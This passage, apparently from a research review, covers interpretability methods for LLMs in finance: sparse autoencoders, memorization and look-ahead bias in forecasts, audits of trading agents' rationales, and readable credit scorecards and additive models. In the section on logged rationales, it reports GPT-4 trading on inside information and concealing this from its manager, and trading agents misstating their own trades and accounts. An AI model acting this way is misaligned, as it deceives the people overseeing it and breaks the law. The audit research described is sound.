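The readable version did better, which suggests that interpretability doesn't have to reduce accuracy. However, the two versions differ in more than readability. The dense embedding comes from Gemma's last layer, which mainly serves to predict the next word, while the internal features come from layer 20. Embeddings from layer 20 would be a fairer benchmark. The full set of internal features also gives the statistical model about twice as many inputs.

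The results for 10 and 50 internal features have another problem. The researchers ranked the features once, using all of their training periods, and kept the same selection for every year, so later data influenced the choice of features for the early portfolios. The figure of 5.22 does not have this problem because it uses the whole set of features.

None of these Sharpe ratios includes trading costs, which would be high for portfolios that change every day. The ratios are also much lower when larger companies get more weight, so a good part of the performance comes from smaller stocks, which usually cost more to trade. Gemma may also have memorized some of the news and price movements during training. Chen and colleagues argue that this affects both versions equally, in which case the comparison between them would still be valid, but the level of returns would not be reliable.

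A readable input is also only part of an explanation. An analyst could read every coefficient if there were 50 internal features, but a weighted sum of 7,278 features is about as hard to follow as a large set of boosted trees.

### Experiments at Barclays

Tatsat and Shater, who work in quantitative analytics at Barclays, applied SAEs to tasks closer to lending. They used Gemma-2B, a smaller model, with 16,384 internal features. Boosting one labelled "credit risk" improved the model's ratings of financial statements. Gemma correctly rated 953 of the statements that human reviewers had marked "very positive", up from 654. The gain in accuracy is useful, but it doesn't explain any of the ratings.

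Their work on bias comes closest to a loan decision. They wrote sentences containing stereotypes, found internal features that these sentences activated, and built a program to flag loan text in which those features made up a large share of the activity. "Applicant is a single mother with irregular income, so high-risk loan" scored 0.41, above the threshold. A sentence saying only that the assessment used income and the debt-to-income ratio scored 0.25 and passed.

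A score of 0.25 for a neutral sentence suggests that many of these internal features respond to something other than bias. The program also checks the wording of a file, not the reasons for a decision, and Gemma did not approve or refuse anyone in the experiment. A model could treat women worse even when their files are neutrally worded, and the program would not flag it. A paired test that changes only the applicant's sex would detect this directly.

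Tatsat and Shater acknowledge that finding an important component does not show how much a credit score affected the final decision. They recommend combining their methods with attributions and note that financial firms have not widely adopted these techniques.

### A perfect score that disappeared

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) is a warning about how easily such research can go wrong. The researchers trained a Mamba network, not an LLM, on about 21 years of daily data for large US stocks. A Mamba network reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary.

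In an earlier version, the researchers used SAE activations to identify whether the market was rising, falling or moving sideways. The F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 1.00. But the inputs included some of the figures that defined the three market states, and the training had explicitly rewarded the network for recognising those states. When the researchers removed both problems, the score fell to 0.398. A simple regression on the raw inputs scored 0.435, and an SAE attached to an untrained network scored 0.364.

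Roy and colleagues withdrew their original findings. A few internal features still correlated with outside measures of financial stress, at up to 0.79 with a St. Louis Fed index. The network could not predict returns, so the failure is weak evidence about what an SAE would find in a capable LLM. The comparison with an untrained network is still worth copying. If the labelling procedure found equally convincing economic topics in a version of Gemma with random weights, the labels would describe the words in the text rather than anything Gemma had learned.

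### Whether SAEs find the model's own concepts

Researchers outside finance have become more doubtful about SAEs since 2025. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used artificial vectors built from 3,200 known directions to check which directions SAEs recovered. In the more realistic of its two tests, some directions appeared far more often than others. Four SAE designs each preserved about 71% of the variation in the vectors, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%. The directions they recovered were mostly the common ones. One of the three weaker designs was JumpReLU, which Google used for its Gemma SAEs. Rare concepts, such as a disputed default, may therefore be among those SAEs are most likely to miss.

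Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a real model, Gemma-2-2B, while holding some of each SAE's parts at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for the readability of their features, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs, and 0.73 for targeted edits of the model's behaviour, compared with 0.72. Readable labels and successful steering are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found concepts the model itself uses, and they are the main evidence for the economic topics in Gemma.

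Simpler tools often work as well as SAEs. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a vector's numbers that researchers fit to labelled examples to detect one chosen concept. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that probes beat SAEs at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts, and that the team was giving fundamental SAE research lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) matched several promising SAE results with simple methods, though they did not rule out other uses for SAEs. By December 2025, the DeepMind team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering in general, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains.

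A probe can find only what someone has thought to look for. *Position* (2025) argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, which would be their most valuable use in lending, where the worrying factors are those nobody suspects. But Chen and colleagues' procedure loses this advantage because it starts from 46 economic topics and discards the 94% of internal features that fall outside them, probably including any that respond to names, religion or a formal tone. It could therefore show only economic reasons, even for a decision that depended on the applicant's religion.

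Anthropic, which did much of the early work on SAEs, has also changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team once aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but now gives more weight to safety work likely to have an effect within 6 to 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to monitor their internal activity. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present the team's preliminary work on a new version of the Jacobian lens, a tool that reads concepts from a model's middle layers with a single linear calculation per layer.

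### What a test on credit decisions would require

No published study has yet used an SAE to explain a live credit decision. Banks are interested but still at the research stage. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool that links internal features to a classifier's predictions and errors, and demonstrates it on news topics. Two of the three researchers work at the US bank Capital One. The French bank Crédit Agricole helped fund *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025), which extracts influential concepts from LLMs.

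A lender would need the model's weights, which rules out most rented models, and an SAE for the exact version it uses. It would also have to check how much information the SAE loses. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) describes how to do this by replacing the model's vector with the SAE's reconstruction and running the remaining layers. The lender could run a few thousand past applications with and without this replacement and count the decisions that change. Where a decision changes, the SAE has lost something that affected it, and an explanation based on the SAE would be unsafe for that applicant.

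The lender could then look for an influence it already knows about. For example, Arcuschin and colleagues used paired applications to find a preference for a formal tone in two versions of Gemma 3. One team could label the internal features without knowing about this preference. A second team would check whether a feature for tone was among the largest contributors in the pairs where the decision changed, and whether suppressing it closed the gap in approvals. As a control, the second team would also suppress randomly chosen features of similar strength.

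## Explaining market forecasts and trades

A trading firm does not have to explain its trades to the companies whose shares it sells. Its own portfolio managers, risk staff and investors want explanations, but they have less to check them against than a lender does. A lender learns within a few years, from thousands of repayments and defaults, whether its model ranks borrowers well. Returns are much noisier, and even the best portfolio that Chen and colleagues built from Gemma's internal features predicted their direction only slightly better than guessing. A model with no skill could explain every trade as fluently as a skilled one.

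Even a complete track record is weak evidence for a long time. If returns are independent from day to day, the standard error of an annualised Sharpe ratio after $T$ years is roughly

$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}$$

A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs about 16 years of returns for that ratio to be two standard errors above zero. After four months the standard error is about 1.7, so a trader with no skill could easily have a ratio of 1.5 by luck.

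### From a headline to a short position

In December 2023 a news service carried the headline "Cigna Calls Off Humana Pursuit, Plans Big Stock Buyback". Cigna and Humana are US health insurers. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, use this headline to show how GPT-4 can turn news into a trade:

1. A program selects headlines that are mainly about one company and drops repeats. These are written rules, so anyone can check why this headline got through.
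2. GPT-4 receives the headline and an instruction to act as a financial expert. It has to answer whether the news is good or bad for Humana's share price in the short term, or that it is uncertain, and then give a reason in one sentence. It answered that the news was bad, because the end of the bid could cost Humana's shares their takeover premium. A program recorded the answer as −1.
3. The portfolio buys equal amounts of every stock with a positive score and bets against every stock with a negative one. The negative side holds about 20 stocks on an average day, so Humana would make up about a twentieth of it. This step is simple arithmetic.
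4. The portfolio enters at the market's opening price and leaves at the close. Whether it makes money depends on what other traders do in between, and GPT-4's answer contains no estimate of how far the price will fall.

Only the second step needs an explanation method. GPT-4 wrote its reason after its answer. When Lopez-Lira and Tang reversed the order for 1,000 random headlines, the scores hardly changed, which suggests that they did not depend on the written reasoning. The reason may still be faithful. An analyst could test it by checking that the answer flips when "Calls Off" is changed to "Resumes" and stays the same when the buyback is deleted. Word-level attributions would give similar information.

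A data vendor's sentiment tool scored the same headline +0.65 for Humana. It may have counted Cigna's buyback as good news for Humana.

### Reading the news and profiting from it

Lopez-Lira and Tang scored nearly 160,000 headlines published between October 2021 and May 2024 about 4,123 US companies. The training data of the GPT-4 version they used ended in September 2021, so it could not have included the outcomes.

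GPT-4 was very good at predicting the market's first reaction to news. For news released overnight, a portfolio that traded before the release would have made money on 93% of days. Nobody can legally make that trade, since the price has usually moved by the time the market opens. Prices then drift more slowly in the same direction, and a portfolio that traded on this drift made money on 58% of days. It earned an average of 34 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a day before costs, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.97. Most of the return came from betting against stocks with bad news, and the drift was much stronger in small companies.

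Trading costs take much of the profit. The portfolio's daily turnover is about 190% of its value, so a cost of 20 basis points per round trip comes to about 38 basis points a day, which is more than the portfolio earns. At 10 basis points per round trip, the Sharpe ratio falls to 1.29.

To find which kinds of news produced the profit, Lopez-Lira and Tang also grouped the headlines by topic and multiplied GPT-4's score by the return that followed. For earnings reports, the initial price reaction strongly matched GPT-4's score, and there was no significant drift afterwards. For insider share transactions, prices continued to move in the predicted direction by a further 26 basis points. This breakdown explains the strategy better than any single rationale because it shows which news other traders are slow to absorb.

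The profits shrank over time, and the Sharpe ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that wider use of LLMs is the cause, since prices adjust sooner when more traders interpret the news well. Consistent with this, *Generative AI and Asset Management* reports that hedge funds using generative AI earned 2–4% a year more than non-adopters, and that their use of it made prices more efficient.

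However, ChatGPT was released only at the end of November 2022, so its popularity cannot explain the first and largest drop. The formula above gives standard errors of about 2 for the first figure and 1.6 for the last, so the decline is probably real, but its size and cause are uncertain.

### When the model already knows the outcome

Testing only on news from after the training cutoff leaves a short test period, so many researchers test LLMs on earlier years. The model may then know what happened next, a problem called look-ahead bias, and present what it remembers as analysis. For example, GPT-5.2 may have relied on memory when it gave the maximum risk score to Silicon Valley Bank's last annual report before the bank collapsed.

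Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, measured how much GPT-4o has memorized. They prompted it for economic figures and share prices by name and date, usually with no other information, and compared its answers for dates before and after its training-data cutoff in October 2023.

| | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| US unemployment rate: average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
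| S&P 500 closing level: average error | 0.6% | 16.9% |
| S&P 500 daily direction, given the two previous closes | 81% correct | 54% correct |
| Year of a day's *Wall Street Journal* front-page headlines | 98% correct | 29% correct |

The third row matters most for trading, because 81% accuracy in predicting the market's daily direction would be extremely profitable. Recall was strongest for famous companies. For month-end prices over the decade before the cutoff, GPT-4o got the direction right 80% of the time for the largest fifth of companies and 49% of the time for the smallest fifth.

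Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that a researcher cannot correct for this by studying the model's answers. Let $Q_t$ be a question about date $t$, $\theta$ the model's actual parameters, and $\theta_t$ the parameters it would have had if its training text had ended at $t$. The researcher wants the answer on the left but sees only the one on the right:

$$\delta_{\theta_t}(Q_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \delta_{\theta}(Q_t)$$

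A model may forecast correctly through skill or because it remembers the outcome from its training data. A wrong forecast doesn't show that the model lacks skill or memory, because it may be imitating what a forecaster at the time would have believed. Knowledge of later events also affects tasks that don't look like forecasting, such as judging an article's tone. A model trained before the 2008 crisis might have called a 2007 article on housing optimistic, while one trained later might call it negative.

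Instructing the model to forget does not solve this. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 and asked about US economic growth in later quarters. When the instruction appeared only in the system prompt, which sets the model's general behaviour, GPT-4o correctly placed growth above or below 2.5% in 98% of those quarters. When the question repeated the instruction, GPT-4o gave no answer for 38 of 51 quarters and was right on 69% of the rest. The 98% figure that the paper emphasises therefore depends on whether the question repeats the instruction. The refusals do not prove forgetting either, because a model can still contain information that it does not output.

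### Hiding names, or training on older text

Masking removes names, dates and numbers from a text to keep the model from identifying the company or year. It often fails on long documents. GPT-4o correctly identified the furniture company Ethan Allen, the quarter and the year from a masked transcript of an earnings call. It named the company in 66% of masked calls by large firms and 31% of those by small firms.

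Single headlines reveal much less about which company they describe. GPT-4o identified the company correctly 7.5% of the time for the largest tenth of companies. Lopez-Lira and colleagues compare this with 1.4% for random guessing, but always naming the company with the most headlines would have scored 7.0%. Identifying a company does not prove that the model remembers the outcome. When GPT-4o saw a month of masked headlines at a time, it correctly named 29% of companies from headlines published after its training cutoff, about the same as for the two years before.

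Masking company names can even improve results. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of LLM trading agents, describes an experiment by Glasserman and Lin in which GPT-3.5's signals earned more on past data with the company names removed. General knowledge about a company apparently distracted the model more than hindsight helped it.

A cleaner solution is to train models only on text from before a fixed date. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve such models, one for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2024. Signals from these models reached a Sharpe ratio of 3.20 on 61,000 daily sets of company headlines. Models whose training text covered the outcomes earned a further 26.4 basis points per standard deviation. Ren and colleagues cite a Sharpe ratio of 0.95 for a similar series, ChronoGPT-Instruct, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two unrestricted models. This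 implies that 54–62% of the apparent predictability was genuine, or more if the unrestricted models are also better at interpreting text.

However, the dated models are small. Each DatedGPT model has 1.3 billion parameters, so a result for one of them is only indirect evidence about a leading model. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) tries to correct an existing model instead. It prompts the model to recall what it remembers, then subtracts the resulting scores from the scores the model gives each possible answer after reading the news. This can reduce inflated returns, but nobody can tell from the answers alone whether the subtraction left some of the memory in place or removed some of the skill.

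The size of the bias varies with the task. Ren and colleagues report that it was modest in one study that predicted next-day returns from news, but that trading agents in another lost 51–62% of their Sharpe ratio when tested on data from after the training cutoff. For inflation, *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT matched standard benchmarks when prompts simulated past dates, but that its real-time forecasts were largely inaccurate and stale.

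Newer models still show hindsight. According to Ren and colleagues, all six 2026 models tested on HindsightBench did so when the prompt included a date. The models' knowledge also ended three to six months before the cutoff their vendors stated. That error is harmless in a backtest that starts after the stated cutoff, but a live agent may lack months of information that its owner assumes it has.

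*Large Language Models* (2024) is more optimistic, arguing that economists can manage leakage through their choice of model and research design. Lopez-Lira and Tang's study of news headlines is a good example, since it tested a frozen model only on news published after its training data ended.

### Orders and the reasons logged beside them

An LLM trading agent usually logs a rationale with each order. *AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared these rationales with what the agents did. The researchers gave each of 13 LLMs a simulated account of one million yuan and a choice of ten stocks from Shanghai's STAR Market. From March to June 2026, each agent decided three times a day whether to trade and filed a report.

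The researchers reconstructed each trade from the changes in the account, then applied eight checks. For example, they compared the number of shares in the report with the number in the account, looked up the cited news to see whether it supported the trade, and checked claims about cash and profits against the ledger. They also listed the important facts in the material available at the time, without seeing the agent's report, and then checked whether the report dealt with them.

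Agents traded at 1,070 points, and 73% of these had at least one gap. The most common gaps were in evidence, at 67% of points. Fewer reports described the wrong trade, but a quarter of Qwen3 235B's did. Claude Haiku 4.5 misstated its own account, or made claims about it that the reviewers could not verify, at 49% of its trading points.

The 73% makes the logs look worse than they are in one respect, because a report fails if it omits a single important fact. But the audit is also lenient, because none of the eight checks tests whether the rationale produced the trade. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a trader under pressure, received inside information. In most runs it traded on the information, and it usually concealed this from its manager. A report that cited real public news to justify such a trade could pass all eight checks.

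A firm could test the rationale by rerunning the decision without the article it cites, but agents are too inconsistent for one rerun to be conclusive. Ren and colleagues cite a study that reran agents more than 4,700 times on identical inputs and found that leading models repeated their decisions between 50% and 96% of the time. If an agent's decision changes in one rerun out of four with nothing altered, the firm needs many runs with and without the article to measure the article's effect.

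*LiveTradeBench* (2025) tested 21 models live over 50 days and examined both their written rationales and their trading behaviour. A second LLM labelled whether each rationale mentioned prices, news or existing positions, which shows only what the agents wrote about. When the researchers delayed the agents' trades, performance fell. This is evidence that the trades depended on current market information, but it does not show which information, or whether the rationales mentioned it.

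The LLM is also only part of the agent. In *When Agents Trade* (2025), Ren and colleagues compared combinations of models and agent designs in live markets and report that the design affected profits more than the model did. An explanation of the LLM's answer would leave out the agent's memory and trading rules.

### Returns against simple benchmarks

In AStockArena, returns ranged from −3.59% to 10.84%, while buying equal amounts of the ten stocks and holding them earned 1.66%. Claude Opus 4.5 earned the highest return, although 68% of its trading points had a gap. That return is weak evidence of skill, because it was the best of 13 results and a portfolio with an annual volatility of 25% typically gains or loses about 14% over 82 trading days by chance.

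Liu and colleagues also replayed the accounts without the flagged trades. Deleting those with evidence gaps raised the average return by 8.86 percentage points. This may be because poorly supported trades lose money, but the filter also removes a large share of all trading, so some of the gain may come from trading less. Measuring that effect would require deleting the same number of trades at random.

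Other trading tests give mixed results. Ren and colleagues report that only one of nine models made money over 24 trading days in DeepFund, while the S&P 500 fell 6.9%. In the first version of another test, StockBench, most models failed to beat a buy-and-hold strategy, but most succeeded in the revised version, where the benchmark gained only 0.4%. In Alpha Arena, six leading models traded cryptocurrency derivatives with real money. Most lost money, and their stated confidence did not correspond to their performance.

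The longest evaluation of LLM trading strategies is also the least favourable. Earlier tests had covered a few stocks for a few months. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) extended them to more than 100 stocks over 20 years. According to Ren and colleagues, the strategies' advantages largely disappeared, and the strategies were too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones. The models' training data covers most of those 20 years, so hindsight should have helped them.

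### Leaks, hidden exposures and misreadings

An explanation is most useful in trading when it reveals a mistake. Ren and colleagues mention a model that named COVID-19 as a risk when it read earnings calls from 2019. A firm can easily search its backtest rationales for such anachronisms, but finding none proves little, because a model can use information from its training without mentioning it. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) offers a more direct check. According to Ren and colleagues, the test estimates, for each company and date, how likely the model is to have seen the outcome in training. Forecasts were better when this estimate was higher, and the link disappeared after the training cutoff, as expected if memorization was the cause.

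Explanations can also expose risks that nobody intended to take. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) describes an LLM that strongly favoured pairs of closely related stocks and justified each stock separately. Suppose two stocks each have a volatility of 20%. A portfolio split equally between them has a volatility of about 14% if their returns are uncorrelated, but 19.5% if the correlation is 0.9. Every rationale may be accurate even if the portfolio is barely diversified. A risk manager would notice this only by reading the rationales together, or by attributing the portfolio's risk to shared causes such as interest rates.

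Misreadings are the easiest errors to catch. The vendor's +0.65 for Humana came without a reason, so an analyst would have had to guess what went wrong. When Gemma predicted that demand for Treasury bills would push up their rate, its explanation contained an error that any bond trader would recognise. That error was a good reason to check the forecast, even if the explanation was unfaithful.

None of this shows that a forecast will hold. *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (2026) had several LLM agents argue before choosing a portfolio, and found that long debates could lower returns even when the reasoning received the highest quality score. Good reasoning about a company doesn't guarantee a profit, because profit also depends on what the price already reflects. If every trader had software that read the headline within a second, GPT-4's reason for betting against Humana would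 be just as sound, but the price would have fallen before the market opened and the trade would earn nothing.

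## Models that can be read without a separate explanation

The methods described so far all start with a model that nobody can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should instead use models that are readable by design, such as scorecards.

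### Rudin's argument

An explanation from a separate method cannot match the model everywhere. If it did, Rudin points out, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and an applicant cannot tell which group their case is in. Even an explanation that predicts the model's output well may use different features from the model. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the US data she has studied, so an explanation could use race to imitate the model, and people who read it might wrongly conclude that the model used race too.

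Rudin's argument that an explanation can misrepresent the model it explains is strongest against LIME, which builds a second model to approximate the first. A counterfactual, which gives the smallest change to an application that would reverse the decision, can be exactly true of a black box. Rudin objects to counterfactuals because the smallest change differs from person to person, and because a loan officer who knows something relevant that isn't in the file still can't tell how much it should change the result.

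Rudin also calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tabular data with meaningful features. Many different models usually fit a limited dataset about equally well, and a large collection of good models probably includes a simple one. This gives a lender a reason to look for a simple model but doesn't guarantee that one exists. It also means that the reason an applicant receives can depend on which of the good models the lender happened to choose, as with retrained boosted trees.

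Complicated models are also easier to use wrongly. COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts, needs more than 130 inputs. If staff have a 1% chance of mistyping each input, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

Rudin accepts that readable models take more expertise and computing to build, and that vendors who charge for each prediction could lose business. She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker rule would require firms to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

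### Reading reasons from a scorecard

A scorecard sorts each feature into bands and gives every band a whole number of points. Lenders often start from the weight of evidence, which compares how common a band is among past borrowers who repaid and those who defaulted:

$$\text{WoE} = \ln\left(\frac{\text{share of repayers in the band}}{\text{share of defaulters in the band}}\right)$$

A logistic regression then gives each feature a coefficient, and the lender rescales the results into points. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that every coefficient is 1 and that 25 points double the odds of repayment. A band's points are then about 36 times its weight of evidence. The invented applicant from the first section might score as follows:

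| Applicant's band | Share of repayers | Share of defaulters | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missed payment | 10% | 30% | −40 |
| Debts at 35–40% of income | 12% | 24% | −25 |
| Loan of $12,000–16,000 | 22% | 24% | −3 |
| Income of $50,000–60,000 | 20% | 16% | +8 |

If everyone starts at 600 points, which represents repayment odds of 20 to 1, this applicant ends at 540, where the odds are about 3.8 to 1 and the default risk is 21%. With a cut-off of 555 points, or a default risk of about 15%, the lender refuses the loan and gives the missed payment and the debts as its main reasons. The same table shows that if the applicant moved to a debt band worth zero points, the score would rise to 565, enough for approval.

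The lender still has to decide which score to measure deductions from. A band scores zero here if it is equally common among repayers and defaulters. Measured from zero, the applicant loses 40 points for the missed payment and 25 for the debts. Suppose a clean payment record is worth +9 points and the lowest debt band +33. Measured from these best bands, the applicant loses 49 points for the missed payment and 58 for the debts, so the order of the reasons reverses. Choosing a baseline in SHAP is the same decision, but here anyone with the points table can see its effect.

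### Additive models and monotonic constraints

A generalised additive model (GAM) replaces the bands with a curve for each feature:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted risk, $\beta_0$ is a constant and $f_j$ is the curve for feature $j$. A scorecard is a GAM whose curves are steps. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a newer GAM from Microsoft Research, learns its curves by fitting small trees to one feature at a time, over thousands of rounds. To find the reasons for a decision, the lender reads the height of each curve at the applicant's value. These heights and $\beta_0$ add up to the predicted log-odds, so *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the heights as exact explanations.

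*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) shows how to keep a feature's curve moving in one direction. One feature in its model is an external risk estimate, where higher is better. The model adds 0.782 to the risk score if the estimate is below 64, another 0.748 if it is below 71, 0.595 if below 76 and 0.768 if below 81. It subtracts 1.094 for everyone whose estimate is available. An applicant at 33 meets all these conditions and gets a total of 1.799, while one at 72 gets 0.269. The researchers require the first four numbers to be zero or more, so a worse estimate can never lower the risk score.

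This is a monotonic constraint, which Nair and colleagues recommended for features such as missed payments. Lenders can also impose it on boosted trees, although the trees remain unreadable. A constrained model could not produce the dip in the LIME example, where the predicted risk fell as debts rose. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) measured how much performance models lose under such constraints on five public credit datasets. On the two large datasets, the loss was usually below 0.2% of ROC-AUC. The effect on calibration, the match between predicted and actual default rates, varied more.

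A purely additive model cannot represent interactions in log-odds. In the earlier example, the risk was 0.10 for a clean applicant, 0.20 with high debts, 0.30 with a past default and 0.60 with both. An additive model that gets the first three right predicts 0.49 for the applicant with both. Adding a term for the pair of features corrects the prediction but makes the model harder to read.

### Accuracy on credit data

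The best-known comparison comes from a 2018 public competition. FICO, the company behind the most widely used US credit score, supplied about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit lines, each with 23 features. Rudin writes that FICO told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards, but FICO described the task in its announcement as building models that were both accurate and explainable.

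IBM's winning entry consisted of two rules with three conditions each. According to *AI Explainability 360* (2021), it was 72% accurate, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. The judges asked data scientists to predict each model's output from its explanations alone, which favours short rules. But two rules only sort applicants into two groups, so a lender couldn't use them to set interest rates or adjust its cut-off.

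Chen and colleagues, whose additive model won a separate award, later compared it with other methods on the same data. Two newer studies make similar comparisons. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) tests models trained on LendingClub loans up to July 2015 on later loans. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) uses data on credit card default in Taiwan. The table gives ROC-AUC.

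| | Logistic regression | Additive model | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO competition data | 0.801 | 0.806 | 0.800 |
| LendingClub | 0.665 | 0.674 | 0.669 |
| Taiwan | 0.719 | – | 0.775 |

On the FICO data, the differences between models are much smaller than the variation between test samples. Sorting the features into bands mattered more than the choice of model, since without it logistic regression scored 0.771 and XGBoost 0.782. The 2018 paper on the additive model, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, offers a likely reason for the similar results: every feature in the dataset was already meaningful. On LendingClub, the EBM came first, but Schwartz and colleagues did not tune the models extensively, so XGBoost may have scored higher with more tuning.

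The Taiwan result is evidence against Rudin's claim, and so is the gap between logistic regression (0.866) and the ensemble (0.954) in Pratama and Tseng's study. However, logistic regression is one of the least flexible readable models, so an EBM might have closed part of either gap. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets and found a predictable ranking for numerical targets, with EBMs near the top. Loan default is a yes-or-no outcome, so a lender can't rely on that ranking to choose a method and has to try several on its own data.

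Replacing an LLM that scores tabular applications with a readable model may not reduce accuracy, since the small LLMs that AlMarri and colleagues tested were less accurate than LightGBM.

### What a gap means at the cut-off

ROC-AUC compares every defaulter with every repayer, including people far from the lender's approval cut-off. If a better model raises a defaulter's predicted risk from 2% to 8%, ROC-AUC can improve, but a lender with a 15% cut-off approves the loan either way.

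The 0.014 gap between Pratama and Tseng's ensemble and their random forest meant that, among 6,517 applicants, the ensemble caught only six more defaults and refused only four fewer good applicants. If a missed default costs five times as much as refusing a good applicant, the ensemble's errors cost 1.8% less than the random forest's.

The larger gap between the ensemble and logistic regression matters. Logistic regression rejected 570 good applicants, compared with 40 for the ensemble, and missed 109 more defaults. On the same assumption, its errors cost about 58% more. The cut-offs in this test balanced two statistical measures instead of a lender's costs, so the figures would change in practice. To estimate how much a readable model would cost, a lender would need to count both kinds of error at its own cut-off.

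### Complexity in readable models

People use the word "interpretable" loosely. AlMarri and colleagues call LightGBM, which is a set of boosted trees, a "transparent and interpretable baseline". A model can also be readable one part at a time but hard to follow as a whole.

Schwartz and colleagues found that a term combining loan size and income in their EBM seemed to make small loans to high earners riskier than large loans to low earners. The separate curves for the two features made sense, and the term only corrects their sum, so the full prediction may have been reasonable. But a loan officer who read the term alone would be misled. Including nine such terms improved the F1 score by at most 0.4%, so the researchers could safely leave them all out. They also found little benefit from using more than 10 of the 87 features.

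The reasons read from a model can also be redundant or incomplete. Chen and colleagues group their features, pick the two groups that add most to the risk, and list the top two conditions in each. For one applicant with a predicted risk of 95.2%, the third reason was an average account age of 48 months or less, and the fourth was an average account age of 69 months or less. The fourth follows from the third, so the applicant gets only three distinct reasons. The procedure would also omit an important condition in a third group. The grouping barely improved accuracy, since a plain additive model scored 0.805.

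Kanziga and colleagues try to measure how much of a prediction is readable. They start with a logistic regression scorecard, which predicts a probability $p_s$, and use boosted trees to add a correction $c$. The readable share is

$$\rho = \frac{p_s}{p_s + |c|}$$

The combined model scored 0.776 on the Taiwan data, about the same as XGBoost. But only 6.3% of borrowers had a readable share of at least 0.9, the threshold for "fully interpretable", and 69.5% of that group defaulted. The formula gives higher shares to people with high predicted risks, as Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge. A correction of 0.05 gives a readable share of 0.92 if the scorecard predicts a risk of 0.60, but only 0.67 if it predicts 0.10. Borderline applicants, who may most need a clear reason, will therefore seldom reach the threshold.

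Kanziga and colleagues also used the model to predict who had a bank account, based on survey data from four East African countries. The share of predictions that depended heavily on the trees was 18 percentage points higher for rural people than for urban people, and 32 points higher for less educated people than for more educated people. In lending, this would be a serious problem because disadvantaged groups would get the weakest explanations. But the formula may have produced much of these gaps. It gives a low readable share to anyone the scorecard rates as unlikely to have an account, which probably includes many rural and less educated people. Repeating the calculation for the probability of not having an account would show how much of each gap remains.

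### Turning text into named facts

A scorecard can use only what someone has put in a column. A small firm's loan file may also contain a business plan, letters and a loan officer's notes. A lender can use an LLM to turn these into columns and then make the decision with a readable model.

Suppose a note records that a bakery lost its largest customer in March and that a signed contract with a hotel starts in June. The lender gives the LLM a fixed list of questions. The LLM answers yes to "Has the firm lost a major customer in the past year?" and "Does a signed contract replace the lost sales?", and quotes the sentence behind each answer. A scorecard fitted to past loans deducts 30 points for the first answer and adds 18 for the second. The owner can see both numbers and dispute either answer.

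A readable formula such as a logistic regression can explain a decision only if its inputs have names. In *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers*, Buckmann and Hill (2024) of the Bank of England trained one on inputs without names. They ran sentences through Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model, and used the 4,096 numbers in its final layer as the inputs. With 100 labelled examples per task, the regression averaged 80% accuracy over 17 text-classification tasks, compared with 77% for GPT-4 answering directly. None of the tasks was a lending decision.

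Each coefficient in the regression applies to a number with no known meaning, so the coefficients don't explain the model's decisions. Buckmann and Hill explain them post hoc by deleting one word at a time and measuring how the result changes. These explanations were stable when the training examples changed. Their rank correlation with one researcher's labels was 0.31 for single words and 0.66 for phrases, which measures their plausibility but not their faithfulness.

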